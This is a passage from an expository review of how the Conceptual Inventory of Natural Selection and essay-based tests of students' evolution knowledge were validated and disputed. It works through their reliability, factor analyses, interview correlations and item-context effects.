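Someone who guessed every answer would score 5 on average, so both sections knew something. The 2.21-point gap between the sections is far too large to be due to chance, and their ethnic mix and sex ratio were nearly identical. Anderson and colleagues suspected that time pressure lowered section A's scores, because another class was waiting to enter its lecture hall. Several students in section A left at least five questions unanswered, while only two in section B failed to finish.

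Unanswered questions can account for only part of the gap. Section A's 110 students would have needed about 243 more correct answers in total to match section B's average. If ten students each left ten questions blank and would have got half of them right, that accounts for only about 50. Hurried reading by the rest of the class or a real difference in knowledge could explain the remainder. If haste was the main cause, CINS scores depend partly on reading speed, and comparisons between classes are fair only when both have enough time.

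KR-20 (Kuder-Richardson formula 20) is Cronbach's alpha applied to questions marked right or wrong. The published figures allow a rough check of the 0.64 reported for section B. The variances of the 20 questions, calculated from each question's share of correct answers in the two sections combined, add up to about 4.4. The variance of section B's total scores is 3.31², or about 11.0. The formula then gives 20/19 × (1 − 4.4/11.0), or 0.63.

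Anderson and colleagues called these reliability values acceptable by comparison with a recommended minimum of 0.60 for classroom tests, though section A fell just short. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability), or about 2 points in both sections. A student who scores 10 could therefore plausibly have a long-run average anywhere from 6 to 14. The error is larger for a change between two tests, so a four-point rise by one student may be only noise. Most of these errors cancel out in the average of a hundred students, so the CINS is much better suited to judging a class than a single student.

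Six questions also separated strong students from weak ones less well than the usual guideline recommends, with point-biserial correlations below 0.30. The lowest, 0.16, was for the finch question on change in a population. The team replied that the CINS is meant to reveal which concepts students understand, not to rank them. This is a fair defence of a single difficult question, since an idea can be important even if hardly any students know it. It also means that the test's main results should be the scores for the ten concepts, which depend on whether the questions really measure ten separate concepts.

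### Whether the questions form ten groups

To find out, Anderson and colleagues used principal components analysis, a method for finding sets of questions that students tend to get right or wrong together. Each set corresponds to a component, and a question's loading on a component measures how strongly the question is associated with it. If students could understand each concept separately, the analysis should ideally produce ten components, with one pair of questions loading on each.

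The usual rules for deciding how many components to keep gave different answers. Parallel analysis, which keeps only the components that are stronger than those found in random data for the same number of people and questions, gave two. A looser rule, which keeps any component that accounts for more variance than a single question, gave eight. The team looked at every solution from two components to eight and chose seven, partly because the groups made theoretical sense.

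The seven components accounted for 53% of the variance in the answers. In nine of the ten pairs, both questions fell on the same component, and five of those pairs shared their component with no other pair. Natural resources shared a component with limited survival, and change in a population shared one with the origin of species. Both combinations are reasonable, since scarcity causes deaths and accumulated change can produce new species. The two questions on the inheritance of variation fell on different components. One was grouped with natural resources and limited survival, a result Anderson and colleagues could not explain, and the other with the origin of variation. They reworded one distractor, hoping that both questions would then fall on the same component.

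The 53% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 20 unrelated questions, each component would account for a twentieth of the variance, so seven would cover 35%, and the strongest seven in a sample of 206 people would cover more than that by chance. The pairing is better evidence. Sorting the questions at random into groups of the same sizes would have kept only about one pair in eight together. Choosing the solution that made the most sense will have improved the result, but it is unlikely to explain why nine of the ten pairs stayed together.

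Students' answers to the two questions in a pair could be correlated for reasons other than understanding. Paired questions often have similar wrong options, so a student drawn to a phrase in one may be drawn to it again in the other. Also, by the stricter rule, only two patterns stood out clearly from chance. The analysis therefore supports the claim that paired questions have something in common, but only weakly supports treating a student's results as ten separate measurements.

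### What seven interviews can establish

The remaining evidence came from the first trial, in which seven volunteers from one class, including Kim, took the test and gave interviews. To see whether test scores would match what students said in conversation, the team counted each student's scientifically correct statements and misconceptions in the interview after the course, and calculated the correct statements as a percentage of the total.

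| Student | CINS score | Distance from CINS average | Interview score | Distance from interview average | Product of the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −20 | 44% | −16.7 | 334 |
| 2 | 40% | −20 | 46% | −14.7 | 294 |
| 3 | 40% | −20 | 53% | −7.7 | 154 |
| 4 | 60% | 0 | 71% | 10.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 70% | 10 | 61% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 6 | 80% | 20 | 65% | 4.3 | 86 |
| 7 | 90% | 30 | 85% | 24.3 | 729 |

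Anderson and colleagues reported a positive correlation without giving its size, but the scores are enough to calculate it. The averages are 60% for the test and 60.7% for the interviews, and the table shows how far each student's scores lie from them. The products of the two distances add up to 1,600, and the squared distances add up to 1,269 for the interviews and 2,600 for the test:

r = 1,600 / √(1,269 × 2,600) = 0.88

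This is a strong correlation from very few people. The standard way to find its margin of error is to convert r to a quantity that varies more evenly from sample to sample:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 1.38

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.5 for seven people. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.40 to 2.36, which corresponds to correlations from 0.38 to 0.98. The interview and the test would share about 14% of their variance at the lower end and about 96% at the upper end.

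One student also strongly influences the result. Student 7, whom Anderson and colleagues call Mark, scored highest on both measures. Without him, the correlation falls to 0.79 and the interval widens to include zero.

The interviews were not independent of the test either. In them, students discussed three of their own CINS answers, explaining what was right or wrong with each option. A student who had misunderstood one of those questions could lose marks on both the test and the interview for the same mistake. The interviewers also sometimes supplied ideas. Mark at first said that the environment causes traits to change. The interviewer asked whether it causes the necessary changes or acts on things already there, and he replied, "I guess it acts on things already there." He then explained the idea well in his own words.

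Seven interviews are enough to find faulty questions, as happened with the salamanders, and to show that some students choose a distractor for the intended reason. They also make it unlikely that the test scores were unrelated to what these students said. But they cannot establish how close the relationship is, or whether it holds for other students. The seven students' scores came from ten questions in the first version of the test, which the team later revised, and they did not take the final version.

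Most of the mismatches were students who seemed to understand natural selection in the interviews but did not score highly on the test. Students with high test scores also did well in the interviews. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the test was hard to read and required finer distinctions, and they noticed that words such as "characteristic" and "dominant" confused some students. On this limited evidence, high scores indicate understanding more reliably than low scores indicate a lack of it.

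Dianne Anderson was already conducting more interviews when the 2002 paper appeared. *Developing and evaluating conceptual inventory of natural selection* (Fisher, Anderson and Williams, 2007), a conference presentation, reported that CINS scores after a course correlated significantly with interviews at the end of the semester. The published summary doesn't give the number of students or the size of the correlation.

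## The dispute over what the CINS measures, 2008 to 2010

The case for trusting CINS scores rested largely on seven interviews with students from one class. In *Measuring Knowledge of Natural Selection*, Nehm and Schonfeld (2008) examined the inventory with more students and compared it with a second kind of test, the Open Response Instrument (ORI). The students were biology majors at a large city university in the north-eastern United States, and most came from ethnic minorities, whom earlier studies had rarely included. After lessons on evolution, 100 students in one class took both tests, and 18 of them also gave interviews. A second class of 82 took only the ORI because the instructor did not have time for both.

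Nehm and Schonfeld concluded that the two tests gave similar results for what students knew but different results for their misconceptions, and that on misconceptions the essays came closer to the interviews. Two of the CINS's developers and a colleague objected, and the two sides debated the findings in the *Journal of Research in Science Teaching* in 2010.

### Five essays and seven key concepts

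The ORI has five questions, three of them from Bishop and Anderson's test:

1. Define natural selection.
2. Explain why some bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics.
3. Explain, as a biologist would, how cheetahs became so fast.
4. Explain, as a biologist would, how blind cave salamanders arose from sighted ones.
5. How would biologists speed up evolutionary change, if they wanted to?

Students had half a page for each answer and about 25 minutes for all five. Two scorers then looked for seven key concepts:

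- the causes of variation, such as mutation and sexual reproduction
- the inheritance of variation
- the capacity to produce many young
- limited resources
- competition, or limited survival
- unequal survival based on inherited traits
- a change in the proportions of individuals with those traits

This list leaves out two of the ten CINS concepts, population stability and the origin of species, and merges the two concepts about variation.

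An answer earned one point for each key concept. The scorers also counted misconceptions, including ones they had not expected, with no upper limit. Some students, for instance, thought that "fit" meant genetically dominant and "unfit" meant recessive.

The two scorers' counts of key concepts correlated at 0.78 and 0.77 on the two questions checked, and their counts of misconceptions correlated at 0.82 on the salamander question. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than a high kappa for each concept would be, because the counts can match even when the scorers disagree about which concepts an answer contains. If one scorer credits an answer with inheritance and competition and the other credits it with mutation and resources, both count two concepts.

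Nehm and Schonfeld expected defining natural selection to be the easiest question. But only 10% of the class that took both tests used three key concepts in their definition, the number required for a sufficient answer, compared with 32% on the question about bacteria. This requirement suits an explanation better than a definition. For example, one student defined natural selection as unequal survival and reproduction among individuals whose traits the environment favours or disfavours. That is a reasonable definition, but the scorers found only two key concepts in it, so it was not sufficient.

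### Turning essays into a percentage

To give each student a single grade, Nehm and Schonfeld used the Natural Selection Performance Quotient. It comes from Nehm and Reilly (2007), in *Biology Majors' Knowledge and Misconceptions of Natural Selection*. Without its exponents, the formula is:

quotient = K / (K + M) × K / 7

K is the number of different key concepts a student used, and M is the number of different misconceptions. The first fraction is the share of the student's ideas that were correct, and the second is the share of the seven key concepts that the student used.

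One student wrote that cheetahs compete with other predators, that mutations made some cheetahs very fast, and that the fast ones found food, survived and passed their speed to their offspring. The scorers found five key concepts: the causes of variation, inheritance, resources, competition and unequal survival. They pooled the ideas from all five of a student's answers, but if we treat this answer as the whole test and count no misconceptions, it scores 5/5 × 5/7, or 71%. If the student had also written that cheetahs grew faster by practising and passed that on, the score would fall to 5/6 × 5/7, or 60%.

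Under this formula, a student who uses four key concepts and no misconceptions scores only 57%. Nehm and Reilly thought such a student should pass, with a score above 65%, so they raised the fractions to powers that produced this result. Nehm and Schonfeld describe the quotient in words and do not print the exponents, but the exponent on K/7 must be below about 0.77 for this student to pass, because (4/7)^0.77 is 0.65. A square root, for example, would raise the score to 76%.

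The exponents make a large difference. In the class that took both tests, students used an average of 3.8 different key concepts and 1.9 different misconceptions. A student with exactly those numbers would score about 36% under the plain formula, but the class's reported average was 74%. The quotient can still rank students sensibly, but the 74% average partly reflects a decision about what should count as a pass.

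A single grade also can't show a teacher whether a student needs to unlearn misconceptions or learn more key concepts. Before the exponents are applied, a student with all seven key concepts and five misconceptions scores 58%, about the same as a student with four key concepts and no misconceptions.

Nehm and Reilly had compared a class taught by active learning with one taught traditionally. After a year of college biology, 70% of the active-learning class and 86% of the traditional class still used at least one misconception. The 2008 study's figures for its two classes give the same percentages, so the two studies probably used the same students.

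### Eighteen interviews and a test about rocks

Nehm and Schonfeld treated the interviews as the best evidence of what a student understood. Each interview lasted about 25 minutes and covered four questions: why DDT no longer kills many mosquitoes, how seals came to hold their breath for 45 minutes, a guppy question from the CINS, and the salamander question from the ORI. Besides counting ideas, they gave each student an overall score of 1 for an accurate working explanation, −1 for a clearly faulty one, or 0 if they could not tell.

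One student, Participant R, scored −1. He thought exposure to DDT had strengthened the mosquitoes' immune systems and that they passed this strength on. He had seen a man on television who injected himself with growing doses of snake venom until he could survive a bite. When the interviewer asked about the man's children, the student said they would have "a little bit of resistance". On a written test, he might have said only that the mosquitoes developed resistance and passed it to their young. A biologist could write the same thing, so the interviewer needed the follow-up questions to find out what he meant.

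The overall interview score correlated at 0.68 with the CINS and at 0.74 with the ORI's quotient. Both results are encouraging, but 18 interviews are too few to show which test is better. The 95% confidence interval is 0.31 to 0.87 for the CINS and 0.42 to 0.90 for the ORI. After the usual conversion to z, the correlations differ by 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.33 after allowing for both coming from the same students. A real difference of this size would take more than 400 interviews to reach statistical significance.

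Nehm and Schonfeld also gave the 18 students a ten-question multiple-choice test about rocks, which they had built from New York State high-school examinations. They wanted evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that a test does not correlate with measures of something else. If students who did well on the rock test also did well on the CINS, the CINS might be measuring skill at multiple-choice tests. None of the measures of evolution knowledge correlated significantly with the rock test, with correlations between −0.30 and 0.19.

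This is weak support, again because the sample was small. With only 18 people, an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.60, so test-taking skill could have affected scores substantially without being detected.

The full class of 100 gives a firmer comparison of the two written tests. CINS scores correlated at 0.58 with the quotient, so students who did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with many exceptions. The number of wrong answers on the CINS correlated at only 0.42 with the number of different misconceptions in the essays.

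The CINS worked fairly well as a multiple-choice test for this class. The average score was 63%, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.78, higher than in the 2002 trial, partly because these students' scores were more spread out. Eight of the 20 questions fell below the recommended minimum for separating strong students from weak ones. A Rasch analysis showed that nearly 15% of the class lay above the hardest question on the scale, so the test could do little to distinguish among the best students.

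### The same concepts in different amounts

Nehm and Schonfeld called the agreement on key concepts excellent, because all seven turned up in the CINS answers, the essays and the interviews. That is a low bar with a hundred students. The table gives the average share who chose the right answers on the CINS, and the shares who used the idea at least once in the essays and interviews. (The interview percentages are out of 17 students rather than 18, a difference that Nehm and Schonfeld do not explain.)

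| Key concept | CINS | Essays | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation and its causes | 59% | 61% | 82% |
| Inheritance of variation | 62% | 71% | 94% |
| Capacity to produce many young | 65% | 18% | 12% |
| Limited resources | 71% | 42% | 24% |
| Competition and limited survival | 75% | 9% | 29% |
| Unequal survival | 82% | 74% | 59% |
| Changing proportions | 40% | 51% | 65% |

Across the seven concepts, the essay and interview columns correlate at about 0.8, but the CINS and essay columns are essentially uncorrelated, at about −0.1. A teacher with only the CINS results would think the class was strong on competition and weak on changing proportions, while a teacher with only the essays would think the reverse.

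Most of the disagreement comes from the ecological concepts in the middle of the table. The CINS has questions about each of them, but a student can give a decent answer to the cheetah question without mentioning how many cubs a cheetah can have. The essays therefore record which ideas come to mind, and the CINS which ideas students accept when they read them.

### Counting misconceptions

The contrast seems starkest in the number of misconceptions, which was 730 on the CINS, 167 on the ORI and 38 in the interviews. The CINS figure covers nearly every answer that was not correct, because each wrong option stands for a misconception and Nehm and Schonfeld counted one whenever a student chose it. A hundred students answered 20 questions each, and the results for each question add up to 1,257 correct answers out of 2,000. That leaves 743, which is 13 more than the number of misconceptions. Those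 13 are probably blanks and choices of an option that the researchers' list of misconceptions does not cover.

The raw totals also depend on how many questions students answered. There were 0.37 misconceptions per question answered on the CINS, 0.33 on the ORI, and about 0.53 in the interviews, so the CINS rate was not unusually high. Some of the 730 misconceptions counted on the CINS will be guesses, whereas students had to come up with the ones in their essays themselves.

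The kinds of misconception differ more than the rates do:

| Misconception | CINS | ORI | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms become a new species because they try, want or need to | 92 | 21 | 4 |
| Mutations occur because an organism tries, wants or needs to change | 63 | 1 | 0 |
| Organisms can always get what they need | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Offspring do not inherit a trait that is no longer useful | 24 | 52 | 8 |
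| Offspring inherit traits acquired during life | 10 | 27 | 8 |
| Other senses sharpen to make up for a lost one | not offered | 17 | 8 |
| The environment directly causes the change | not offered | 15 | 2 |

Use and disuse, which Nehm and Schonfeld counted under the fourth row, was the most common misconception in the essays but only the twelfth most common on the CINS. They took this as a sign that the essays were more accurate, because the interview results matched those from the essays.

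The design of the three instruments explains part of this result. Only two of the 60 wrong options on the CINS express use and disuse, so students had few chances to choose it. The salamander question, which invites that mistake more than any other question, appears in both the ORI and the interview, so the 18 students answered it once on paper and again in person. The idea that other senses sharpen to replace a lost one also comes up mainly in answers about blind salamanders. An interview built from CINS questions might have agreed better with the CINS.

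Nehm and Schonfeld also found eight kinds of misconception in the interviews, all of which were among the ten most common in the essays. They reported that the ten most common were the same in both, but they filled ninth and tenth place on the interview list with two that no interviewee mentioned. The agreement is still good, and it shows that these students made similar mistakes in the essays and interviews on overlapping questions.

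### Two groups of seven students

Before presenting their own interviews, Nehm and Schonfeld criticised those in the 2002 paper. The paper's conclusion says that the seven biology majors interviewed all understood natural selection. But Nehm and Schonfeld pointed out that, according to the table of results, three of the seven failed the interview and four failed the CINS. The abstract also calls the seven students non-majors. Nehm and Schonfeld found this confusing and gave it as one reason for doing their own study.

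The contradiction is only apparent, because Anderson and colleagues interviewed two groups of seven. The encouraging remark in the conclusion refers to the advanced ecology students, while the table gives the scores of the volunteers from a class for non-majors. The conclusion would have been clearer if it had specified the group.

The rest of the criticism is valid. Besides relying on so few interviews, the 2002 paper gave no evidence of discriminant validity, did not define a score that would count as mastery, and did not show that scores improve when students learn. The last omission matters because teachers give the test before and after a course.

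### The reply to the defence in 2010

Anderson, Fisher and Smith answered with a defence of the inventory, *Support for the CINS as a Diagnostic Conceptual Inventory* (2010). Nehm and Schonfeld replied in *The Future of Natural Selection Knowledge Measurement* (2010) and accused them of treating the inventory as sacrosanct. Nehm and Schonfeld's summary of the defence may leave out its best arguments, because they were arguing against it.

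Part of the exchange concerned the older essay questions. Anderson, Fisher and Smith objected that "blind cave salamander" is a misleading name and that something as complex as sight could not disappear after a short time in a cave. Nehm and Schonfeld replied that leading journals use the name, that some cave salamanders have only vestigial eyes or none, and that complex features can evolve in under 10,000 years. Nehm and Schonfeld have the stronger biological argument, and the ORI question gives no length of time. But scientists' use of the name does not show whether students misunderstand it, and neither side offered evidence on that. Anderson, Fisher and Smith also criticised the question about ducks, which Nehm and Schonfeld had not used.

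Anderson and colleagues had criticized Bishop and Anderson's questions as too simple, meaning that they leave out the details of a real case. Nehm and Schonfeld replied in 2008 that students found the ORI hard. This is a weak answer, because a question with few details can be very hard. Their better reply was that a paragraph about guppies may leave the questions that follow just as abstract for students who have never watched guppies evolve.

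Another complaint was that Nehm and Schonfeld had ignored the analysis that grouped the 20 questions into components. They replied that they had compared it with their own. In the 2002 analysis, both questions in nine of the ten pairs fell in the same component. In their 2008 analysis, this was true of only four pairs, and one large component contained questions on many concepts. They concluded that the components did not represent separate concepts in these students.

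Their published figures do not support that comparison. The 2002 analysis used rotation, a step that redivides the components so that each question attaches mainly to one of them. Nehm and Schonfeld also describe their loadings as rotated, and report that the first component explains 12.3% of the variance. But the squares of its printed loadings add up to about 4.1 out of 20, or 21%. The loadings on the first two components are also uncorrelated in the way unrotated loadings must be. The table therefore seems to show loadings from before rotation, when the first component captures whatever all the questions have in common. We would then expect a large first component whether or not students understand the concepts separately.

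The defence also cited favourable results that were unpublished and unreviewed, and Nehm and Schonfeld refused to consider them. That standard is fair, but they did not follow it in their own reply, which relied on a conference paper for the claim that some CINS questions may work differently for different groups of students of equal ability, and on an unfinished manuscript for evidence of what experts write.

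### Whether the CINS overestimates knowledge

Anderson, Fisher and Smith denied that there was any evidence that the CINS overestimates what students know. Nehm and Schonfeld replied with the example of population stability, the idea that most populations stay about the same size. Nearly 70% of the class appeared to understand this idea on the CINS, but none of the same students mentioned it in an essay or an interview. Nehm and Schonfeld called this a 70% measurement difference and said it should count as evidence of overestimation.

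The argument fails because leaving an idea out of an answer does not show ignorance of it. No question on the ORI is about population size. A person who explains fast cheetahs by mutation, inheritance and unequal survival has no particular reason to add that the number of cheetahs stays steady.

The best counterexample comes from Nehm and Schonfeld themselves, who had also put ORI questions to ten experts on evolution. None of the ten mentioned population stability either, so by the reasoning applied to the students, they would not know that populations tend to be stable. Nehm and Schonfeld used the result to argue that, contrary to Mayr, the idea is not an essential part of natural selection. They may well be right, and several of the biologists they cite leave it out of their definitions. But if an explanation is complete without the idea, its absence from a student's essay doesn't show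 that the student is unaware of it.

There are better reasons to doubt the 70%. Of the two questions about population stability, 85% of the class got one right and 49% got the other right. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed blindly among four options, then 80% knew the answer to the first question and 32% knew the answer to the second. A teacher can't tell from these results which figure is nearer the truth. An open question about what usually happens to the size of a wild population, and why, would have tested the claim directly.

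The results for the other concepts do not show that the CINS generally overestimates understanding either. For competition, resources and the capacity to produce young, the average share of students who chose the idea on the CINS is much higher than the share who used it in an essay. For variation, inheritance and changing proportions, the essay share is higher, in some cases only slightly.

### Forced choice and mixed explanations

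Nehm and Schonfeld's more general objection was that most CINS questions make students choose between a scientific idea and a misconception, when many students hold both. In the class that took both tests, 86% of students used at least one misconception in their essays, but the average student also used about four of the seven key concepts.

One student's answer about cheetahs contains both kinds of idea. The student wrote that faster cheetahs survived and the others died, which is unequal survival, but also that the fast ones positioned their legs in a certain way and that over generations this became "an environmentally controlled mutation". Nehm and Schonfeld call such explanations mixed or synthetic models. They found one in Darwin's work too. He thought natural selection had enlarged the eyes of a cave rat, while disuse alone had affected the other cave animals.

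Suppose a student thinks that brown beetles appeared because the population needed to hide, and that they then survived more often than green ones. On a multiple-choice question about the beetles, this student could choose either the option about need or the one about survival. A teacher who took that answer as the student's whole view would miss the correct half of the explanation in the first case and the mistake in the second.

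This is a weakness of a single question, but the CINS has separate questions on where variation comes from and on who survives. The beetle student should get survival right and the origin of variation wrong. The class results fit this pattern. On unequal survival, 82% of answers were right, compared with 29% and 64% on the two questions about the origin of variation. So the CINS can reveal a mixed explanation when the mistake and the correct idea belong to different concepts. It does worse when they belong to the same concept, as when a student thinks that some mutations are random and others happen because the organism needs them.

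The essay scores are uncertain for a different reason. Nehm and Schonfeld added up each student's ideas across five answers, so a student who answers the bacteria question correctly but explains the salamanders by disuse would appear to have a mixed model, though neither answer is mixed. In the class that took both tests, the number of misconceptions in one answer was often unrelated to the number in another, so some students probably changed their explanation from one question to another.

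### Unequal pairs

The CINS has two questions for each concept, and its developers treated them as parallel. According to Nehm and Schonfeld, the defence accepted that the questions in a pair differed in difficulty but did not address the implications. They argued that experts look at the concept behind a question while students respond to surface features such as the animal, so two questions that seem the same to an expert can bring out different ideas in students.

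In the 2008 class, 29% of students correctly answered the finch question on the origin of variation, and 64% the lizard question. On natural resources, 83% answered the finch question correctly and 58% the lizard question. If a teacher gave the finch question on variation before a course and the lizard question afterwards, the share of correct answers would rise by 35 percentage points even if the class had learned nothing.

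Nehm and Schonfeld therefore warned against splitting the pairs of questions between a test before a course and one after it. The warning is sound for individual concepts, but for total scores it depends on the split. Questions 1 to 10 cover each concept once, as do questions 11 to 20, and this class averaged 63.5% on the first half and 62.2% on the second because the hard and easy questions happened to balance.

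The differences between questions also vary from one group of students to another. Scores on the two questions about population stability were 36 points apart in this class, but the questions were equally hard for the students in the 2002 trial. If the finches alone made one question easier, the gap should have appeared in both groups. Only a study that changed the animal and kept everything else the same could show how much the animal matters.

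### Knowing the pieces without the whole

Nehm and Schonfeld did not think a perfect score on the CINS would show that a student understands natural selection, because the questions deal with its parts one at a time. A student might know that beetles vary, that they inherit their colour and that birds eat many of them, and still be unable to combine these facts to explain why the population turned brown. Nehm and Schonfeld thought teachers should care more about how students combine the ideas.

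The worry is reasonable, and an essay question at least lets students put together an explanation. But the ORI's scoring rules have the same weakness. A student gets a point for each key concept that appears anywhere in the five answers, so seven correct remarks in unrelated sentences, one for each concept, would earn a perfect quotient.

In the study, only the overall interview score measured whether a student had an accurate working explanation as a whole. The CINS correlated with that score at 0.68, close to the ORI's 0.74. So among these 18 students, those who knew more of the separate ideas also tended to be better at using them together. Some could still have scored highly on the CINS but explained evolution badly. Nehm and Schonfeld did not report how many did, though that number would have tested their objection better than anything in the exchange.

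Despite the sharp tone of 2010, their practical advice had been moderate. They recommended using the CINS for key concepts and the ORI for misconceptions until someone built a better test. The obstacle was time, since they could score and analyse about 100 CINS papers in an hour, while the same number of essay tests took more than 20 hours and two trained scorers. Their proposed solutions included multiple-choice options that combine correct and mistaken ideas, as students do, and computer programs that analyse written answers.

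## Written explanations and the effect of the example chosen, 2009 to 2016

Bishop and Anderson asked students about a trait that cheetahs gained and a trait that cave salamanders lost, so the two questions differ in more than the animal. When students explain the salamanders' loss by disuse, a teacher can't tell whether they have trouble with salamanders, with caves or with the loss of any trait. To find out, the teacher would need questions that differ in only one feature.

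### Gaining a trait and losing one

In *Item feature effects in evolution assessment*, Nehm and Ha (2011) analyzed 1,200 written explanations from undergraduates majoring in biology. They kept the organisms and traits the same but varied whether the trait appeared or disappeared, and whether the question compared members of one species or two different species. For example, a question within a species might ask how some beetles came to have horns, while a question between species might ask how a horned beetle species evolved from a hornless one. The researchers counted the key concepts and misconceptions in each explanation and compared the results across question types.

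Students used more misconceptions and fewer key concepts when explaining the loss of a trait than when explaining a gain. This was true within and between species, for both animals and plants. Questions about two species always produced more misconceptions than questions about one, but for gained traits, the number of species made no difference to the key concepts students used.

Losses might be harder to explain because their advantage is less obvious. A student explaining how cacti gained spines can point to an advantage and work back to the plants that had it. It is harder to see why cacti would lose their spines. Perhaps spineless plants had more material left for seeds, or perhaps nothing ate cacti any longer and mutations that spoiled the spines did no harm. The explanation "The spines went because nothing used them" is much quicker to think of and sounds complete.

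But part of the gap may come from the scoring. The scorers' list of misconceptions includes energy reallocation, the idea that an organism stops making a useless part and uses the energy elsewhere. Nehm and Ha's students used both this idea and disuse to explain losses but not gains. Students can therefore make more of the listed mistakes on a question about loss. That could raise the count of misconceptions, but it can't explain why key concepts became rarer.

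With 1,200 explanations, even a small difference can be statistically significant. *Effects of situated learning and clarification of misconceptions on contextual reasoning* (Aptyka and colleagues, 2022) gives averages from which we can work out how large the difference is. In the two groups compared, students averaged 0.86 and 0.93 misconceptions on gains, and 1.27 and 1.43 on losses, a difference of about 0.3 of a standard deviation in both groups. The difference in key concepts is smaller, at most 0.2 of a standard deviation (3.60 against 3.18 in one group and 3.55 against 3.41 in the other). A gap of this size would matter when comparing two classes, but many individual students would show no gap or the opposite one.

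Taking more biology courses does not seem to remove the effect. *Level Up*, a conference abstract about upper-division students, reports that they also answered questions about gained and lost traits differently (p = 0.006). They were likely to mention fitness and variation in the population when asked about a gained trait, but reliably mentioned only variation when asked about a lost one.

### Plants, people and unfamiliar animals

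The organism in a question also affects how students answer. Opfer, Nehm and Ha (2012), in *Cognitive foundations for science assessment design*, started from a theory of how people become experts. On this theory, people keep their mistaken ideas alongside the correct ones, but use the correct ones more often as they learn. Their knowledge also becomes less tied to the examples they learned it from. If so, the choice of organism should affect weak students more than strong ones.

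They tested this with 320 students, varying whether the organism was a plant or an animal and whether it was familiar. Students used the central concepts of natural selection most often for animals and familiar plants, and superficial features of the question influenced the low performers most. Mistaken ideas appeared alongside correct ones at every level, though more often among the low performers. The pattern fits the theory, but the study compared stronger students with weaker ones, so it does not show that any one student grew less dependent on the example by learning more.

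The later study, *Examining Gender Differences in Written Assessment Tasks in Biology* (2016), gives results for individual questions. Federer and colleagues collected the answers between 2009 and 2012 at a large university in the American Midwest. The table gives the difficulty of eight questions on a Rasch scale, where a higher figure means students used fewer key concepts. About 660 students answered the first set of questions and about 640 answered the second.

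| Set | Organism and trait | Change | Familiar? | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snail, teeth | gained | yes | 2.74 | 2.75 |
| 1 | Prosimian, tarsi (ankle bones) | gained | no | 3.42 | 3.86 |
| 1 | Elm, winged seeds | gained | yes | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| 1 | Labiatae (the mint family), pulegone | gained | no | 3.67 | 3.95 |
| 2 | Snail, poison | gained | yes | 2.52 | 3.14 |
| 2 | Elm, winged seeds | gained | yes | 3.23 | 3.68 |
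| 2 | Penguin, flight | lost | yes | 3.82 | 4.07 |
| 2 | Rose, thorns | lost | yes | 3.15 | 3.70 |

The snail question was the easiest in both sets, and the question about the unfamiliar plant was the hardest in the first set. Familiarity here includes the words in the question as well as the organism. A student who has never seen the word "pulegone" (a chemical in mint oil) may write little because the question is obscure.

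In the second set, students had more difficulty with the penguin's loss of flight than with the snail's gain of poison, as Nehm and Ha would predict. But the rose's loss of thorns was no harder than the elm's gain of winged seeds. Because these questions also differ in organism and trait, they are weaker evidence about the effect of loss than Nehm and Ha's matched questions. They show, however, that the choice of organism or trait can matter as much as whether the trait was gained or lost.

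Questions about plants are sometimes easier than questions about animals. One group in the same project answered questions about a snail gaining teeth, a grape gaining tendrils, a mouse losing claws and a lily losing petals. The women used an average of 3.08 key concepts on the two plant questions and 2.50 on the two animal questions, and the men used 3.31 and 2.83. The grape question was the easiest of the four, so choosing two plants is not enough to make two questions equally hard.

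Heredia, Furtak and Morrison (2016), in *Exploring the influence of plant and animal item contexts on student response*, used multiple-choice questions and found a clearer disadvantage when the example was a plant. They wrote four questions in two versions, one about an animal and one about a plant, and 709 high-school students answered all eight. The average score was 1.85 out of 4 on the animal versions and 1.30 on the plant versions, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation.

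Students also made different mistakes about animals and plants. On the origin of new traits, 40% chose the correct answer about a blue jay and 24% about a prickly pear cactus. In another pair of questions, 40% thought a chili pepper plant had changed itself in response to its surroundings, compared with 22% for a skunk. On the meaning of fitness, similar shares answered correctly (34% for the animal and 37% for the plant), but students who answered incorrectly tended to choose strength for the animal and long life for the plant. On the plant question, 30% chose long life, compared with 19% on the animal question, so a teacher who asked only about animals, as the CINS does, would have underestimated how common that mistake is.

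Heredia and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Nettle in which questions about people brought out more correct ideas about variation and fewer misunderstandings than questions about other animals. That may be because everyone has noticed how much people differ. *Students explain evolution by natural selection differently for humans versus nonhuman animals* compares students' explanations for people and cheetahs at several points during biology teaching, and the species also predicted what students wrote.

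### A sentence with changeable parts

All this suggested a new kind of test. Nehm, Beggrow and colleagues (2012), in *Reasoning about natural selection*, presented Assessing Contextual Reasoning about Natural Selection (ACORNS), which is less a fixed list of questions than a way of producing them. Every question has the same frame:

*How would biologists explain how a living species of X with Y evolved from an ancestral species of X without Y?*

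For a lost trait, "with" and "without" change places. X can be a well-known or obscure animal, plant or bacterium, and Y can be a body part, such as claws, or a feature such as fur color. The question writer can also ask about a population instead of a species, or ask how "you", rather than biologists, would explain the change. The last choice matters for students who reject evolution, as Bishop and Anderson had realized. By 2014 there were at least 86 questions of this type.

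The frame allows comparisons that the ORI did not. The ORI's five questions differed in wording, organism, trait and task all at once, so nobody could tell which difference had changed the answers.

The scoring follows the ORI closely. In the version that Federer and colleagues used, scorers look for the ORI's seven key concepts and an eighth, non-adaptive reasoning, which covers explanations that do not rely on selection, such as chance changes in a small population. They also look for six misconceptions, including need as a goal, use and disuse, acquired traits and energy reallocation. A shorter version has six key concepts and three misconceptions.

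Scorers give credit for the ideas in an answer, not its vocabulary. One student explained the elm's winged seeds with "Natural selection, the need for more efficient seed dispersal". The scorers found no key concepts, because naming natural selection doesn't explain anything, and counted the appeal to need as one misconception, though whether every such appeal should be marked down is disputed. Another student wrote that winged seeds helped trees survive and reproduce, which earned one key concept, and then that the trees developed the seeds because this aided them, which counted as one misconception. *EvoGrader* (Moharreri and colleagues, 2014), a paper about a program for scoring such answers, gives an example in which a student gets credit for variation by saying that some elm seeds were "shaped a little differently from the others", with no need to use the word "mutation".

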